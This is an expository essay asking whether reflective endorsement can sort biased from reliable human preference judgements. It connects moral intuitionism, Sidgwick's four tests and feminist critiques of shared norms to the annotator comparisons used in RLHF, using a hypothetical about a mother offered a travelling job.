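# Can reflective endorsement separate biased from reliable human preference judgements?

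## What it means to sort biased judgements from reliable ones

Reflective endorsement means continuing to stand by a judgement after thinking about it, the reasons for it and where it came from. Moral philosophers rely on it heavily because they have no instruments for checking a judgement. They usually think harder and see which judgements survive. It is less clear how well this separates reliable judgements from biased ones. When people judge one act, policy or piece of advice better than another, some of their judgements come from social norms they would reject if they noticed the norms' influence. With careful thought, people might recognise such judgements as biased, or they might only learn to defend them with better arguments.

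In *A Feminist Defense of Moderate Moral Intuitionism*, Cameron (2014) writes that the most immediate justification most people have for a moral view is their sense that something is right or wrong, but that harmful social forces help shape this sense. The problem is that someone who cannot tell which of their intuitions are distorted has reason to doubt them all. The same problem arises in artificial intelligence because developers train models on people's judgements about which of two replies is better, so a norm that biases those judgements can also bias the model.

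In a hypothetical case, a mother of young children is offered a job that involves long trips, and she asks an AI assistant what to do. The assistant produces two replies, one urging her to refuse the job and the other explaining how she could make it work. An annotator, someone a developer pays or recruits to compare AI outputs, prefers the first reply and says it is better for the children. The annotator may know something about how young children cope with long absences. Or the annotator may have absorbed a norm that mothers, unlike fathers, should stay close to home, and may have come up with "better for the children" only after choosing. The choice and the stated reason are the same either way, and the annotator may not know which explanation is true.

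### Judgements, intuitions and endorsement

A preference judgement is a judgement that one option is better than another, whether somebody makes it in moral thought or while rating AI replies. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) separate three things that the looser word "preference" can mean: a disposition to choose one option, a liking for it, and an all-things-considered judgement in its favour. Only the judgement is something a person can be asked to defend. The three can easily differ in the same person. The annotator might find the winning reply preachy, and might have taken the job in the mother's place, but still judge refusal the better advice.

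An intuition is a state in which something seems true without the person inferring it from anything else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuition* (2012) gives a good reason to distinguish intuitions from opinions, which some philosophers treat as the same. Something can still seem true to people who have stopped believing it. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, one of two equal lines looks longer even to a person who has measured both. Moral intuitions may work the same way. The norm about mothers could still seem true to an annotator who rejected it years ago, and when busy, the annotator could report how it seems instead of what they believe.

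Considered judgements are more select. John Rawls used the term for judgements that a person makes calmly, confidently and without a personal stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* points out that, unlike intuitions, they may rest on inference. It also warns that these conditions don't restrict what the person concludes, so someone can have the ability, the opportunity and the desire to decide rightly, feel sure of the answer, and still be grossly mistaken. If the annotator is rested, reasonably informed and has nothing to gain, the judgement about the travelling mother counts as considered even if the norm alone produced it. Reflective endorsement also requires a second look at the judgement, including its reasons and its history.

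### Bias, noise, taste and disagreement

A biased judgement comes from an influence, such as a social norm, that does not track what makes the option better. A reliable judgement comes from a process that usually gets the matter right. Both definitions concern how a judgement is formed, so a biased judgement can be correct by luck. For example, this particular mother might do well to refuse. A social origin does not by itself make a judgement biased. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that many perfectly good preferences, such as a parent's concern for a child or a feminist's wish to uphold a norm of equality, consist partly of other people's values and norms. A judgement based on a norm is biased when the norm, in the case at hand, does not track anything that bears on the answer.

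Bias also differs from random noise, and here some mathematics helps. AI researchers often model human choice with a rule called Boltzmann rationality, on which the probability of a choice rises exponentially with its value to the chooser. For two options A and B with values U(A) and U(B), the rule gives

P(choose A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(U(A) − U(B))))

where β measures how dependable the chooser is. At β = 0 the choice is a coin toss, and as β grows the chooser picks the better option almost every time. For any β above zero, the better option wins more than half the time, so errors of this kind wash out with numbers. Suppose 101 people judge independently and each is right with probability 60%. The majority is then right about 98% of the time. Now suppose a norm that they all share pushes each person's chance of being right down to 40%. The majority is wrong about 98% of the time, and hiring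 more people makes it worse. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues stress that real human departures from good choice are often systematic, as when the wording of a question changes the answer, and that noise models miss this.

Two annotators can also differ without either of them making a mistake. They may differ in taste, as when one likes short replies and the other likes warm ones. They may also differ in their values, which is a deeper disagreement. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) adopts Rawls's idea of reasonable pluralism, which is that people who reason well from the same evidence still hold contrasting beliefs about how to live. An annotator might think that any parent of small children should put time at home before a career. Many people would disagree, but their disagreement alone isn't evidence of bias. The view starts to look like bias if the annotator applies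 it only to mothers and, when asked, can't point to anything about women that justifies the difference. The line can be hard to draw because people usually describe their biases as values.

### How comparisons train an AI model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses comparisons like the annotator's to train a model. The model writes two or more replies to the same message, and annotators mark which is better, some giving their own opinion and some applying a written standard. Developers collect these marks as preference data and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each reply a score. Training adjusts the scores until the replies annotators chose tend to score higher than those they rejected. In the common version, the difference between two scores represents β(U(A) − U(B)) in the formula above. Developers then train the first model, by trial and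 error, to write replies that the reward model scores highly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that annotators mostly answer narrow questions, such as how well a reply follows the instructions or whether it is harmless, so the data record how good a reply is of its kind more than what the annotators want for themselves.

This arithmetic does not filter out a shared norm. If seven annotators in ten prefer the reply urging the mother to refuse, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, whether the seven know a good deal about children or only know what people expect of mothers. A more sophisticated fitting method does not obviously help. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018, in a result that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draw on, that behaviour alone does not determine what a person wants and where the person errs, even if the learner favours simple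 explanations. The same choices fit a sensible person with ordinary preferences and a person who consistently acts against their own preferences. Telling preferences from errors therefore requires evidence beyond the choices, and the person's own second thoughts are an obvious place to look.

Reflective endorsement already has a different use in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. Gabriel argues that theorists should look for fair principles that can win reflective endorsement from people whose moral beliefs vary widely, rather than for the true moral theory to build into machines. Such principles might come from an existing overlap of opinion, for instance on human rights, from what people would choose without knowing their own place in society, or from democratic procedures. Endorsement in this sense applies to principles, and its political purpose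 is to keep some people from imposing their values on others. It does not necessarily catch errors that everyone shares, because a population could endorse a principle, still endorse it after seeing it in practice, and hold the same prejudice throughout. Gabriel recognises this problem, noting that people in the past accepted serious injustices, and warns against tying AI too closely to present-day morality.

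### Two readings of "reliable"

If there are moral facts, "reliable" has its everyday meaning. A reliable process is one whose judgements usually match the facts, as a good thermometer's readings usually match the temperature. Cameron takes this view, treating moral statements as true or false and intuitions as fallible evidence about them, so that the sensible aim is to find and reduce errors without hoping for certainty. Moral judgements are hard to calibrate, though. An engineer can check a thermometer against a better one, but a person who doubts one moral judgement can compare it only with other moral judgements, which may come from the same upbringing.

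On the other reading, the better option is the one the person would endorse under better conditions, with fuller information, a calmer mind and a more vivid sense of what each option involves, and no independent fact is needed to make it better. Philosophers have developed this idea most fully in accounts of what is good for a person. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that the two are incompatible. Her actual desire is a poor guide to what would benefit her, and her informed desire seems a better one. Subjectivists, whose view Sobel defends, go further and hold that informed desires make things good for a person. On their view, marrying someone else would be good for her because she would want it if she understood her situation.

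David Enoch objected in 2005 that this position undermines itself. People replace a watch's batteries because the correct time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If it did, any reading would be right and nobody would have a reason to fix the watch. So, Enoch argued, anyone who wants to improve the conditions of judgement must already believe in a right answer independent of the judgement. Sobel replies that a careful ice cream tester has people cleanse their palates, varies the order of the flavours and makes sure that nobody has just brushed their teeth. These precautions let people respond to what the ice cream is really like, without presupposing that there is a correct favourite flavour.

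The reply works well for information and less well for social norms. Learning how children fare when a parent travels resembles cleansing the palate, since it gives the annotator a truer picture of the options. But anyone who adds "and free of sexist assumptions" to the list of better conditions must already have decided, on other grounds, that the norm about mothers is a distortion. Information alone may not remove the norm. Gabriel recalls Hume's point that full information and sound reasoning about means are compatible with any ends, and cites Amartya Sen on adaptive preferences, which people form when their options are limited or unjust and they come to want what is available. Sen writes that someone who has had a life of misfortune "may be more easily reconciled to deprivations" than others, so such a person might know all the facts and still ask for little.

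On this second reading, endorsement under better conditions is part of what makes a judgement right, so it makes no sense to ask whether that endorsement gets things right. But nobody has ever collected an endorsement under ideal conditions. Researchers can only collect endorsements from actual people, who have incomplete information and perhaps ten minutes to spare, and it remains an open question whether these predict what the same people would endorse under better conditions. Someone who believes in moral facts must likewise ask whether the judgements people actually endorse tend to match those facts.

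### Endorsement as a diagnostic test

That makes endorsement something like a medical test. A judgement passes if the person still stands by it after reflecting, and a pass is informative only if reliable judgements pass more often than biased ones. Let r be the share of judgements that are reliable, p the rate at which reliable judgements pass, and q the rate at which biased ones pass. If every judgement is one or the other, which is a simplification, Bayes' rule gives

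P(reliable, given a pass) = rp / (rp + (1 − r)q)

Suppose that 700 of 1,000 judgements are reliable and 300 are biased, and that 90% of the reliable ones, or 630, pass reflection. If 80% of the biased ones also pass, they add 240, and a judgement that has passed is reliable with probability 630/870, or about 72%. That is only two percentage points higher than before reflection. If only 30% of the biased ones pass, they add 90, and the probability rises to 630/720, or 87.5%. The pass rate for reliable judgements is equally high in both cases, so how well reflection sorts the judgements depends almost entirely on q, the pass rate for biased ones.

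| Biased judgements that pass | Confidence after a pass | Confidence after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 87.5% | 25% |
| 80% | 72% | 54% |
| 90% | 70% | 70% |
| 95% | 69% | 82% |

At 90% the test provides no information, and confidence stays at its starting 70%. Above 90%, passing counts slightly against a judgement, as in the last row. This could happen in practice because a norm that everyone around a person shares comes with ready-made reasons, so a judgement based on it could be easier to stand by than a sound judgement that goes against custom.

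Several checks can separate biased from reliable judgements better than one can, provided that they fail on different judgements. Each independent pass multiplies the odds that a judgement is reliable by p/q. With q at 30% the multiplier is 3, so one pass raises the odds from 7:3 to 7:1, a confidence of 87.5%, and a second raises them to 21:1, or about 95%. If later checks let through exactly the same judgements as the first, confidence stays at 87.5% however many times the person passes.

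The percentages here are illustrations, and real values of q are hard to obtain. To measure how often biased judgements pass, a researcher needs a set of judgements already known to be biased, and using endorsement to identify them would be circular. One option is to introduce the influence deliberately. A researcher can ask some people the travelling-parent question about a mother and others about a father, keep everything else the same, and measure how much of the gap between the two groups remains after both have had time to reflect.

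## Intuitions as fallible evidence and Sidgwick's four tests

If people can check a moral judgement only against other moral judgements, some of these must carry weight without argument, or the checking could not begin. Intuitionists therefore treat intuitions as basic evidence, which needs no further support. Fallibilists among them add that any intuition may be wrong.

*Moral Intuition* (McMahan, 2013) describes how such an inquiry might go. Someone thinking about abortion may distrust their opinions on it, perhaps because of a religious education they have since rejected, or because feminist sympathies might make them dismiss the fetus too quickly. So they begin with something they are surer of, that killing a person is worse than killing a mouse, and ask why. They may notice that killing an animal seems worse the more the animal loses by dying, whereas killing an old person seems no less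 wrong than killing a young one. They can then make progress without relying on the opinions they distrust, by asking whether a fetus has the features that explain this pattern.

The alternative is to start from a theory. Peter Singer suggested in 1974 that intuitions about particular cases probably come from discarded religions, warped views of sex and customs that once helped groups survive, and that it would be best to forget them. (Later critics, such as Sharon Street, appeal to natural selection.) McMahan replies that people accept physics over common sense because its theories predict events and give control over nature. No moral theory has comparable support, and philosophers don't even agree on what would count as such support. McMahan observes that when Richard Hare's version of the Golden Rule turned out to imply that remaining childless is generally wrong, readers examined the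 argument on its merits rather than going back to Hare's earlier books to check the foundations. McMahan admits that this does not settle much, since doubts about theories are no reason to trust intuitions.

Cameron looks for a positive reason in Michael Huemer's principle that if something seems true to a person, and the person has no reason to doubt it, then the person has at least some justification for believing it. Huemer argues that people who reject this principle do so because it seems false to them, and so rely on it themselves. But the principle applies to all seemings alike. Bedke points out in *Intuitionism in Ethics* that it would justify the beliefs of people whom a demon had deceived about everything. It would also give an annotator to whom it seems that mothers belong at home some justification for believing so. A stricter view counts a seeming as justification only if it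 comes from a reliable process, but then someone has to find out which processes are reliable.

### Bealer on what an intuition is

*Intuition and the Autonomy of Philosophy* (Bealer, 1998) describes these seemings and distinguishes them from hunches. A logic student reads that if P or Q is true, then P and Q cannot both be false. The student may have no reaction at first, and a moment later it seems true. A hunch that a coin is in someone's left hand vanishes when the hand opens and is empty. An intuition can persist even after a proof that it is mistaken, just as the Müller-Lyer illusion persists for people who know the lines are equal.

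Bealer's example is the early set theory axiom that every condition picks out a set containing exactly the things that meet it. One such condition is "is a set that does not contain itself". If the set it picks out contains itself, that set fails the condition, so it does not contain itself. If the set does not contain itself, it meets the condition, so it does contain itself. The axiom leads to a contradiction and must be false. Bealer knows this, yet the axiom still seems true to him. He thinks that authority and intimidation easily weaken beliefs but seldom weaken intuitions. This resistance helps both sound and mistaken intuitions survive social pressure.

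Bealer holds that intuitions count as evidence because they have a dependable connection with the truth. Cameron shows why luck would not be enough by imagining someone who guesses a random number generator's output correctly 99% of the time by pure chance, and whose guesses are still no evidence of the next number. For Bealer, the connection holds for theories that people would reach in very good cognitive conditions, with enough intelligence, attention and memory. He does not think that each intuition is dependable on its own, or even that one person's best attempt to organise their intuitions into a theory must succeed. He thinks that people approach such good conditions only by working together, perhaps over generations, and may never come close enough. He also denies that a psychology experiment could test the connection. His account therefore gives no estimate of how often a tired annotator's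 intuitions are right.

Bealer's defence is also limited to intuitions that present their content as necessary, as something that could not be otherwise. It seems obvious that a house will fall if someone digs away the ground beneath it, but it doesn't seem impossible for it to stay up, so Bealer leaves this judgement out. "This mother should turn down the job" is closer to the judgement about the house, because it depends on how her children would cope. Bealer also excludes bare inclinations to believe something, and compares them to a supposed "hardwired" inclination to think other races inferior. Excluding them would keep many biased judgements out of the evidence, if people could tell their own inclinations from their intuitions.

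### Audi on self-evidence

Robert Audi starts from the proposition instead of the mental state. He calls a proposition self-evident if it is true and adequately understanding it justifies believing it. Someone who believes it on the basis of that understanding also knows it. His examples in ethics are the principles of the twentieth-century intuitionist W. D. Ross, such as that having promised to do something is a reason to do it.

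A self-evident proposition need not be obvious. Audi's example is that a grandmother can give birth to her own grandchild. This is possible because a woman could carry her daughter's embryo, but many people have to think before they see it. In *Understanding, self-evidence, and justification*, Audi (2018) stresses that knowing what a sentence means is not yet adequate understanding. As Cameron reports it, a person must also be able to apply the proposition to a good range of cases, see some of what follows from it and distinguish it from similar claims. This takes time, and people manage it to different degrees, so a reasonable person can understand a moral principle fairly well and not yet believe it. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick made a related point in *The establishment of ethical first principles* (1879), that even if a principle needs no proof, a person may still need some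 reasoning to connect it with what they already accept.

Audi's definition of self-evidence covers only truths, so a self-evident proposition can't be false, but a person can easily be wrong about which propositions are self-evident. Audi distinguishes knowing that a principle is true from knowing that it is self-evident, so two people can agree that pointless cruelty is wrong while disagreeing about how they know it. He also grades self-evidence from hard to soft. "If no philosophers are cowards, then no cowards are philosophers" is self-evident in the hard sense. Normal adults grasp it at once and cannot help believing it, nothing more basic supports it, and no later discovery could undermine their justification. Moral principles need only be self-evident in the soft sense, which requires none of these features. Someone can therefore have good grounds for accepting a principle, meet a strong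 objection and rightly revise their view.

Kappel (2002) argues that because Audi's notion of self-evidence commits him to so little, it becomes harder to show that any propositions are self-evident at all. Philip Stratton-Lake objects in *Intuition, Self-Evidence, and Understanding* that understanding a proposition cannot justify believing it, and that the intuition does the justifying. In an example of Sarah McGrath's, which Bedke quotes, a person might perfectly understand the claim that it is wrong to encourage children to smoke but have no justification for believing it, presumably because they know nothing about what smoking does. Similarly, nobody can confirm the annotator's reason, "better for the children", by understanding it more deeply.

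Even sound intuitions rarely settle what to do. Ross held that they reveal considerations for and against an act, and that people need judgement to weigh them. His list of duties includes both doing good to others and improving oneself, so the travelling mother has duties on each side. Cameron, following Audi, therefore allows intuitionists to draw also on resources such as reflection, discussion, imagination and comparison with similar earlier cases. Reflection gives understanding time to develop. Imagining a fortnight in the household may reveal something the mother's short message omitted, such as who would put the children to bed, and remembering families who managed may correct a guess about how badly it would go. In discussion, the annotator may learn of a consideration they had missed. Audi also asks intuitionists to take account of "the apparent intuitions of others", especially on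 controversial questions. The word "apparent" matters because other people can report only what seems true to them, and they too may have mistaken a habit for an intuition.

### The four tests

These resources do not include a criterion for when to stop and accept a judgement. Sidgwick proposed four conditions for this in *Methods of Ethics* (7th ed., 1907). He thought that a seemingly self-evident proposition that fully meets them has "the highest degree of certainty attainable", and that the premises of any trustworthy argument must come close to meeting them.

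**Clear terms.** The proposition must be worded clearly and precisely, because Sidgwick wanted to catch agreement that exists only because the words are vague. He found that almost everyone accepts common-sense moral rules while they are general, but that this agreement disappears as soon as someone makes the rules definite enough to apply.

**Careful reflection.** The proposition must still seem self-evident after the person has thought about it attentively. Sidgwick wanted to rule out strong feelings mistaken for intuitions, since people tend to call whatever they desire desirable. An opinion can also look self-evident because of "the familiarity that comes from frequent hearing and repetition", or because of custom. Sidgwick's example was etiquette. People often see what is polite as immediately and clearly as they see what is right, and only realise after some thought that the rule has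 no authority beyond polite society. He added that people notice similar conventions in other people's morality, so they should suspect some in their own.

**Consistency.** The propositions a person accepts as self-evident must not contradict one another. A contradiction proves that at least one of them is false or needs qualifying. It also suggests that the person may have mistaken a rule of thumb for a basic principle. Once the person adds the necessary exceptions, the corrected rule may no longer seem self-evident. Sidgwick complained that writers on ethics often noticed such conflicts and put them aside for later.

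**No unexplained dissent.** Truth is the same for everyone, so if two people contradict each other, at least one of them is wrong. Sidgwick argued that if I have no more reason to suspect the other person of error than to suspect myself, I should move towards neutrality. This condition guards against errors peculiar to one person, which that person may be unable to see. Agreement does not prove a principle, however, and someone who believes it only because everybody else does has not seen for themselves that it is true.

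Sidgwick relied mainly on careful reflection to remove social bias. He claimed that rigorously demanding self-evidence removes even the hidden influence of authority and tradition, which accustom people to accepting common assumptions without question. His claim implies that few biased judgements would pass the diagnostic test. He offered examples but no measurements, and he conceded that Descartes's method of asking whether one clearly and distinctly sees a thing to be true does not give "complete protection against error". Cameron keeps all four tests but treats them as values to weigh against one another.

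### The tests applied to a rule about mothers

Consider the rule that may lie behind the annotator's choice, "A mother should put her young children before her career."

The annotator first clarifies the terms. "Put before" might mean giving the children's needs a lot of weight, or refusing any job that interferes with time at home. "Young" might mean under two or under ten. A version precise enough to apply is: "A mother of children under five should refuse work that takes her away for a week at a time, if the family can manage without the money." Many people who agreed with the original will now hesitate, and some will want to know who else is at home to look after the children.

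Next the annotator reflects on the precise version, asking whether it seems true in itself or only sounds familiar. Part of its appeal probably comes from a factual belief that a week's absence harms small children. If so, the rule is not self-evident, even if it is correct, and the annotator should check the evidence for that belief. The annotator might also notice that breaking the rule feels improper in much the way bad manners do. But the rule may seem as true as ever after an hour of reflection.

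The consistency test compares the rule with the annotator's other convictions. Suppose the annotator also believes that a father in the same position may take the job, and that a parent's sex makes no difference by itself to what the parent owes a child. If a mother and a father are in otherwise identical circumstances, the rule forbids the mother to take the job, the conviction about fathers permits the father to take it, and the conviction about sex requires the same answer for both. The annotator must give up at least one of the three, but consistency alone doesn't determine which. They could drop the rule, extend it to fathers, or decide that sex matters after all.

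Finally, the annotator looks for dissent and easily finds it. The annotator must then judge whether the dissenters are more likely to be mistaken, for instance because they know less about children. The result depends heavily on whom the annotator asks. Sidgwick told readers to consult "the body of persons on whose moral judgment" they were prepared to rely, and a person who has absorbed the rule may well rely on others who have absorbed it too. In a town where everyone accepted the rule, the annotator would find no dissent.

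The rule does badly on the tests, and an annotator who applied them honestly would see its weaknesses. "Parents have a strong reason to care for their young children" does much better, but it doesn't settle whether the mother should take the job. Sidgwick faced the same difficulty on a larger scale. He concluded that common-sense rules generally fail the tests, and looked for self-evident principles "of real significance". Bedke reports that he accepted, among others, the principles that one person's good matters as much as anyone else's and that a rational person should aim at good in general, not merely at some part of it. Sidgwick combined these with some claims about what is good to argue for utilitarianism, the view that people should maximise happiness. Ross also relied on self-evidence but rejected this kind of theory, so it is doubtful that Sidgwick's own principles pass the test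 of dissent.

### Do intuitions need outside confirmation?

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argues that no moral intuition justifies a belief unless the person has independent confirmation. Bedke lists his grounds. Moral views affect people's interests, which makes partiality likely. People disagree, often with no reason to think one side more likely to be right. Emotion clouds their judgement, and irrelevant changes in wording alter their answers. Some moral beliefs may also come from suspect sources, such as the influence of the rich and powerful. Sinnott-Armstrong compares relying on an intuition to relying on one thermometer from a box of a hundred when some are unreliable. A sensible person would check the reading against something else. *Moral Intuitionism Defeated?* (Ballantyne and Thurow, 2013) sets out his conclusion as a dilemma before replying to it. If people have no reason to think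 that their moral beliefs are reliably formed, those beliefs are unjustified. If they do have such a reason, Sinnott-Armstrong says, their justification comes by inference from it, so the intuition alone was not enough.

Some of this disagreement is not about basic principles. Bedke notes that two people who argue about boiling lobsters alive may disagree only about whether lobsters feel pain. Other people accept the same considerations but weigh them differently. But moral philosophers, including intuitionists, still disagree about basic principles after years of thought, and missing facts can't easily explain all of that disagreement.

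The experimental evidence concerns framing effects, in which people's answers change with the wording or order of the questions. In 1996, Lewis Petrinovich and Patricia O'Neill asked participants about diverting a runaway trolley from five people towards one. On average, participants slightly disagreed with diverting the trolley when the description mentioned the one person's death and slightly agreed when it mentioned saving the five, although the consequences were identical. Sinnott-Armstrong concludes that informed people should assign "a large probability of error" to moral intuitions in general.

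Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, replies that the size of the effect matters, and that Sinnott-Armstrong never calculates it. Demaree-Cotton estimates the share of people whose answers depend on the framing by comparing how many give a particular answer under each of two framings. In a 1996 experiment by Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron, participants rated how immoral it was for a man to lie about a defect in the car he was selling when the buyer was a stranger, an acquaintance and a friend. Among those who read about the stranger first, 88% rated lying to the friend as worse than lying to the stranger, compared with 66% of those who read about the friend first. Demaree-Cotton infers a 22% chance that a given participant's answer depended on the order, whereas Sinnott-Armstrong's own example of too much error is a 45% chance.

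The reply is fair as far as framing goes, but the stable 78% of answers can still include errors. If all the changes ran in one direction, 66% of people would say that lying to the friend is worse whichever order they read, and 12% would deny it in both. The other 22% would be wrong in one order and right in the other, which adds about 11 percentage points of error on average. The stable answers add another 12 points if lying to a friend really is worse, or 66 if it is no worse. The experiment can't distinguish these cases, because a prejudice that affects people in the same way under both orders doesn't change the difference between the two sets of answers. A small framing effect is therefore weak evidence that a judgement is free of social bias.

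Bedke replies instead that many of these studies record participants' approval or judgement, neither of which need match what seems true to them. This defends intuitions against some of the evidence, but it does not defend preference data, because annotators supply judgements.

Ballantyne and Thurow attack the last step of the dilemma. They argue that facts about bias cast doubt on an intuition's power to support a moral belief, rather than counting directly against the belief, so removing the doubt restores the original support. Someone who hears that a shop may have tinted lamps should hesitate before calling a coat blue. If the lamps turn out to be ordinary, the shopper can trust their eyes again and doesn't have to infer the coat's colour from facts about lamps. Similarly, a person with good reason to think that partiality, framing and other biases did not affect an intuition can rely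 on it again.

Both sides accept that people who know about these distortions should check their intuitions for them. They disagree over whether a successful check justifies the judgement or only lets the intuition justify it. For an annotator, whether the check is possible matters more. A change of wording or order is easy to try, and a personal stake is often easy to spot. The influence of powerful people on what a whole society finds obvious is much harder to rule out, because the annotator grew up under that influence.

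## The feminist objection that the checks share the distortion

Feminist philosophers argue that the same social norms shape both a person's judgements and the standards they use to check them. The annotator who grew up with a rule about mothers, for example, also grew up with ideas about what a good reason looks like, whose opinion deserves a hearing and how an ordinary family lives. If these philosophers are right, a person can check a biased judgement sincerely and carefully and still approve it. Cameron defends intuitionism but thinks this is the strongest objection to it, and builds it from the work of Marilyn Frye, Elizabeth Anderson and Margaret Urban Walker.

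### How a norm gets into the checks

In *The Politics of Reality* (1983), Frye argued that people absorb the restrictions others place on them and then enforce these on themselves. This makes oppression hard to see in any single encounter, since the man may mean no harm and the woman may feel no pressure. Frye's example is how people constantly mark and announce who is male and who is female. The habit comes with a "strong and visceral feeling" that nothing in the world matters more than this distinction. Cameron counts the feeling as a moral intuition, at least sometimes, because people don't infer it from anything and it seems to them to need no support. Bealer might call it a bare inclination instead, but the person who has it may not be able to tell the difference.

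Fallibilists already accept that some intuitions are wrong. Cameron gives two reasons why this isn't enough. Sexist intuitions have helped to sustain terrible wrongs, so a moral theory can't treat them as occasional mistakes. They also feel just like sound intuitions. People today can give many reasons for rejecting them, but those reasons draw on today's intuitions, and someone with sexist intuitions could likewise use their own to reject today's.

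Checks can also produce false confirmation. Cameron cites a 1995 article by Anderson about early IQ tests on which girls scored higher than boys. According to the article, the testers found this embarrassing, so they cut sections on which girls did better and added questions on which boys did better. Anyone who later used the revised test to compare the sexes could have taken the scores as independent support for what the testers had already assumed.

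A norm can even change the facts that people consult. *The methodological is political*, an essay on feminist social criticism, argues that the biased views of elites misrepresent how things are, but that the world they seem to reveal is in one sense real, because sexism helps to structure it. Suppose everyone in a town expects mothers to stay close to home. Schools ring the mother when a child is ill, and few fathers learn the bedtime routine. The household may then go badly when a mother travels for a week. An annotator who looks will find accurate evidence of this, but it doesn't show that children need their mothers more than their fathers.

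Walker is concerned with the people who do the checking. She wants to know whose claims to knowledge other people believe, and why. She isn't much troubled by the traditional sceptic's question of whether moral knowledge exists. Nobody certifies knowledge alone, since everyone relies on a community for standards of evidence and for other people's word. Doubt about one person's credibility therefore extends to the credibility of others. The community's members resist beliefs that conflict with its norms and may never question beliefs that fit them.

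In the earlier diagnostic example, 700 of 1,000 judgements were reliable and 300 were biased. Suppose that 100 of the biased judgements come from influences peculiar to one person, such as a grudge, and that 30% of these pass any given check. The other 200 come from norms that also shape the checks, so they pass 90% of the time, as often as reliable judgements do. If the checks are otherwise independent, confidence in a judgement that passes rises from 70% to 75% after one check and to about 77% after three. It can never rise above 700/900, or about 78%, however many checks the person adds, because removing every private error would still leave two shared errors for every seven reliable judgements.

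### Family First and the regress

In Cameron's main example, someone could embezzle money that would help their family, and they would almost certainly never be caught. It seems true to them that people should always do what is best for themselves and those close to them, an intuition Cameron names Family First, so they decide to take the money. They then talk discreetly to friends and colleagues, think about where Family First came from and what it reflects about their community, and conclude that embezzling would be wrong.

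Reflection seems to have worked. But Family First may still seem true to them, and they overruled it by relying on other intuitions, namely that the opinions of morally responsible friends carry weight and that a dubious social origin casts doubt on an intuition. If they need a reason to trust Family First, they also need a reason to trust these, and any reason they give will eventually rest on a further intuition. Learning the history of Family First does not end the regress, because a sound intuition can happen to have a dubious origin.

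Perception faces a similar regress. People who doubt their eyesight can check it only by looking again, using another sense or asking someone else. They don't usually conclude that perception is worthless, because the senses tend to fail in different conditions. Someone who can't see a wall in fog can still touch it. The regress becomes a serious problem for moral judgement if the intuitions people use to check for an error share that error.

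The checks probably don't share the distortion in the embezzlement case. Most people disapprove of embezzlement, so the friends' shared norm corrects a private temptation. But the same checks could reinforce the annotator's bias. Friends who also think that mothers should stay close to home would agree with the annotator, and the rule might appear to come from generations of experience with children. Cameron's example therefore shows the checks correcting someone who wants to break a shared norm, which is easier than finding a fault in the norm itself.

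### Is the dilemma exhaustive?

Cameron considers two ways to stop the regress and argues that neither is open to an intuitionist. One is to compare Family First with one's other intuitions and drop it if it clashes with most of them. Cameron classes this as coherentism, the view that beliefs are justified by fitting together, but intuitionists are foundationalists, who hold that some beliefs are justified without support from others. Coherence is also a poor safeguard if sexist norms shaped most of a person's intuitions, because another sexist intuition would fit in well and a sound one might clash.

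The person could instead appeal to a deeper fact, and say that intuitions are trustworthy because evolution gave people ones that generally do them good, or because God communicates through them. But then that fact justifies the trust, and the view is no longer intuitionism.

The dilemma isn't exhaustive, because a check on an intuition doesn't have to be the source of its support. A listener may reasonably believe a single witness until a more credible one contradicts them, without holding that testimony counts only when witnesses agree. In the same way, a foundationalist can accept an intuition without support and give it up when it conflicts with a stronger one. Cameron later allows this, saying that someone very confident of one moral principle may treat a conflict with it as a reason to reject a new principle.

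Outside evidence can also give a reason for doubt without becoming the foundation of ethics. Discovering that people invented a rule to excuse a profitable injustice is a reason to doubt the rule, just as the rumour of tinted lamps in Ballantyne and Thurow's shop is a reason to doubt the colours seen there. Cameron similarly argues that intuitionists may use a cultural test of intuitions because it tests intuitions and is not their source.

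An intuitionist can therefore accept both kinds of check. But the checks will reveal a norm's influence only if some of the intuitions or evidence they rely on are free of that influence. Whether any are depends on how far social influence extends, and classifying theories as foundationalist or coherentist does not help us determine that.

### Moody-Adams on affected ignorance

Michele Moody-Adams thinks philosophers exaggerate how far culture limits people's moral knowledge. Her 1994 article criticises what she calls the inability thesis, the claim that growing up in a culture sometimes leaves people unable to know that certain acts are wrong. She suspects that many of these people are guilty of affected ignorance, choosing not to know what they can and should know. For instance, free men and women in ancient Greece benefited from slavery and so had good reason not to examine it closely.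 *Willful Ignorance* (2017) quotes her view that widespread affected ignorance is the main obstacle to moral progress in social practices.

She also argues that people create cultures and pass them on, and that cultures are not agents that can do things to people. Creating and passing on a culture takes judgement, because no set of customs covers every new situation. A culture that destroyed its members' capacity for judgement would be "creating the conditions for its own demise". A culture that has lasted must therefore have left that capacity largely intact, and its members can use it to examine what they were taught.

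*Culture and Responsibility* (Benson 2001) defends a modest version of the inability thesis, on which culture sometimes impairs some people's capacity for some moral judgements. Its first example is Aristotle, who had every incentive not to examine slavery but examined it anyway. He knew of ethical objections to it, rejected the usual Greek justifications and concluded that some slavery was natural and therefore just. Affected ignorance does not explain this well, because Aristotle seems to have tried to find out whether slavery was just. Benson suggests that his social position kept him from seeing the evidence. Oppressive practices conceal the abilities of the people they harm, and an aristocrat who never worked beside slaves would have seen little of what they could do.

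The case that someone is unable to criticise slavery is stronger for a man born into it in ancient Greece who partly accepts it. He was raised to think of himself as someone else's equipment, and almost everyone he meets treats slavery as an unalterable necessity. To criticise it, he would have to see it as something people made and could change. Moody-Adams replies that anyone who has learned a language can form the sentence "there are no slaves" and so can imagine a world without them. Benson answers that forming a sentence takes much less than imagining a society. Aristotle playfully described tools that would anticipate their owners' wishes and make slaves unnecessary, but this brought him no closer to seeing how real people could live without slavery.

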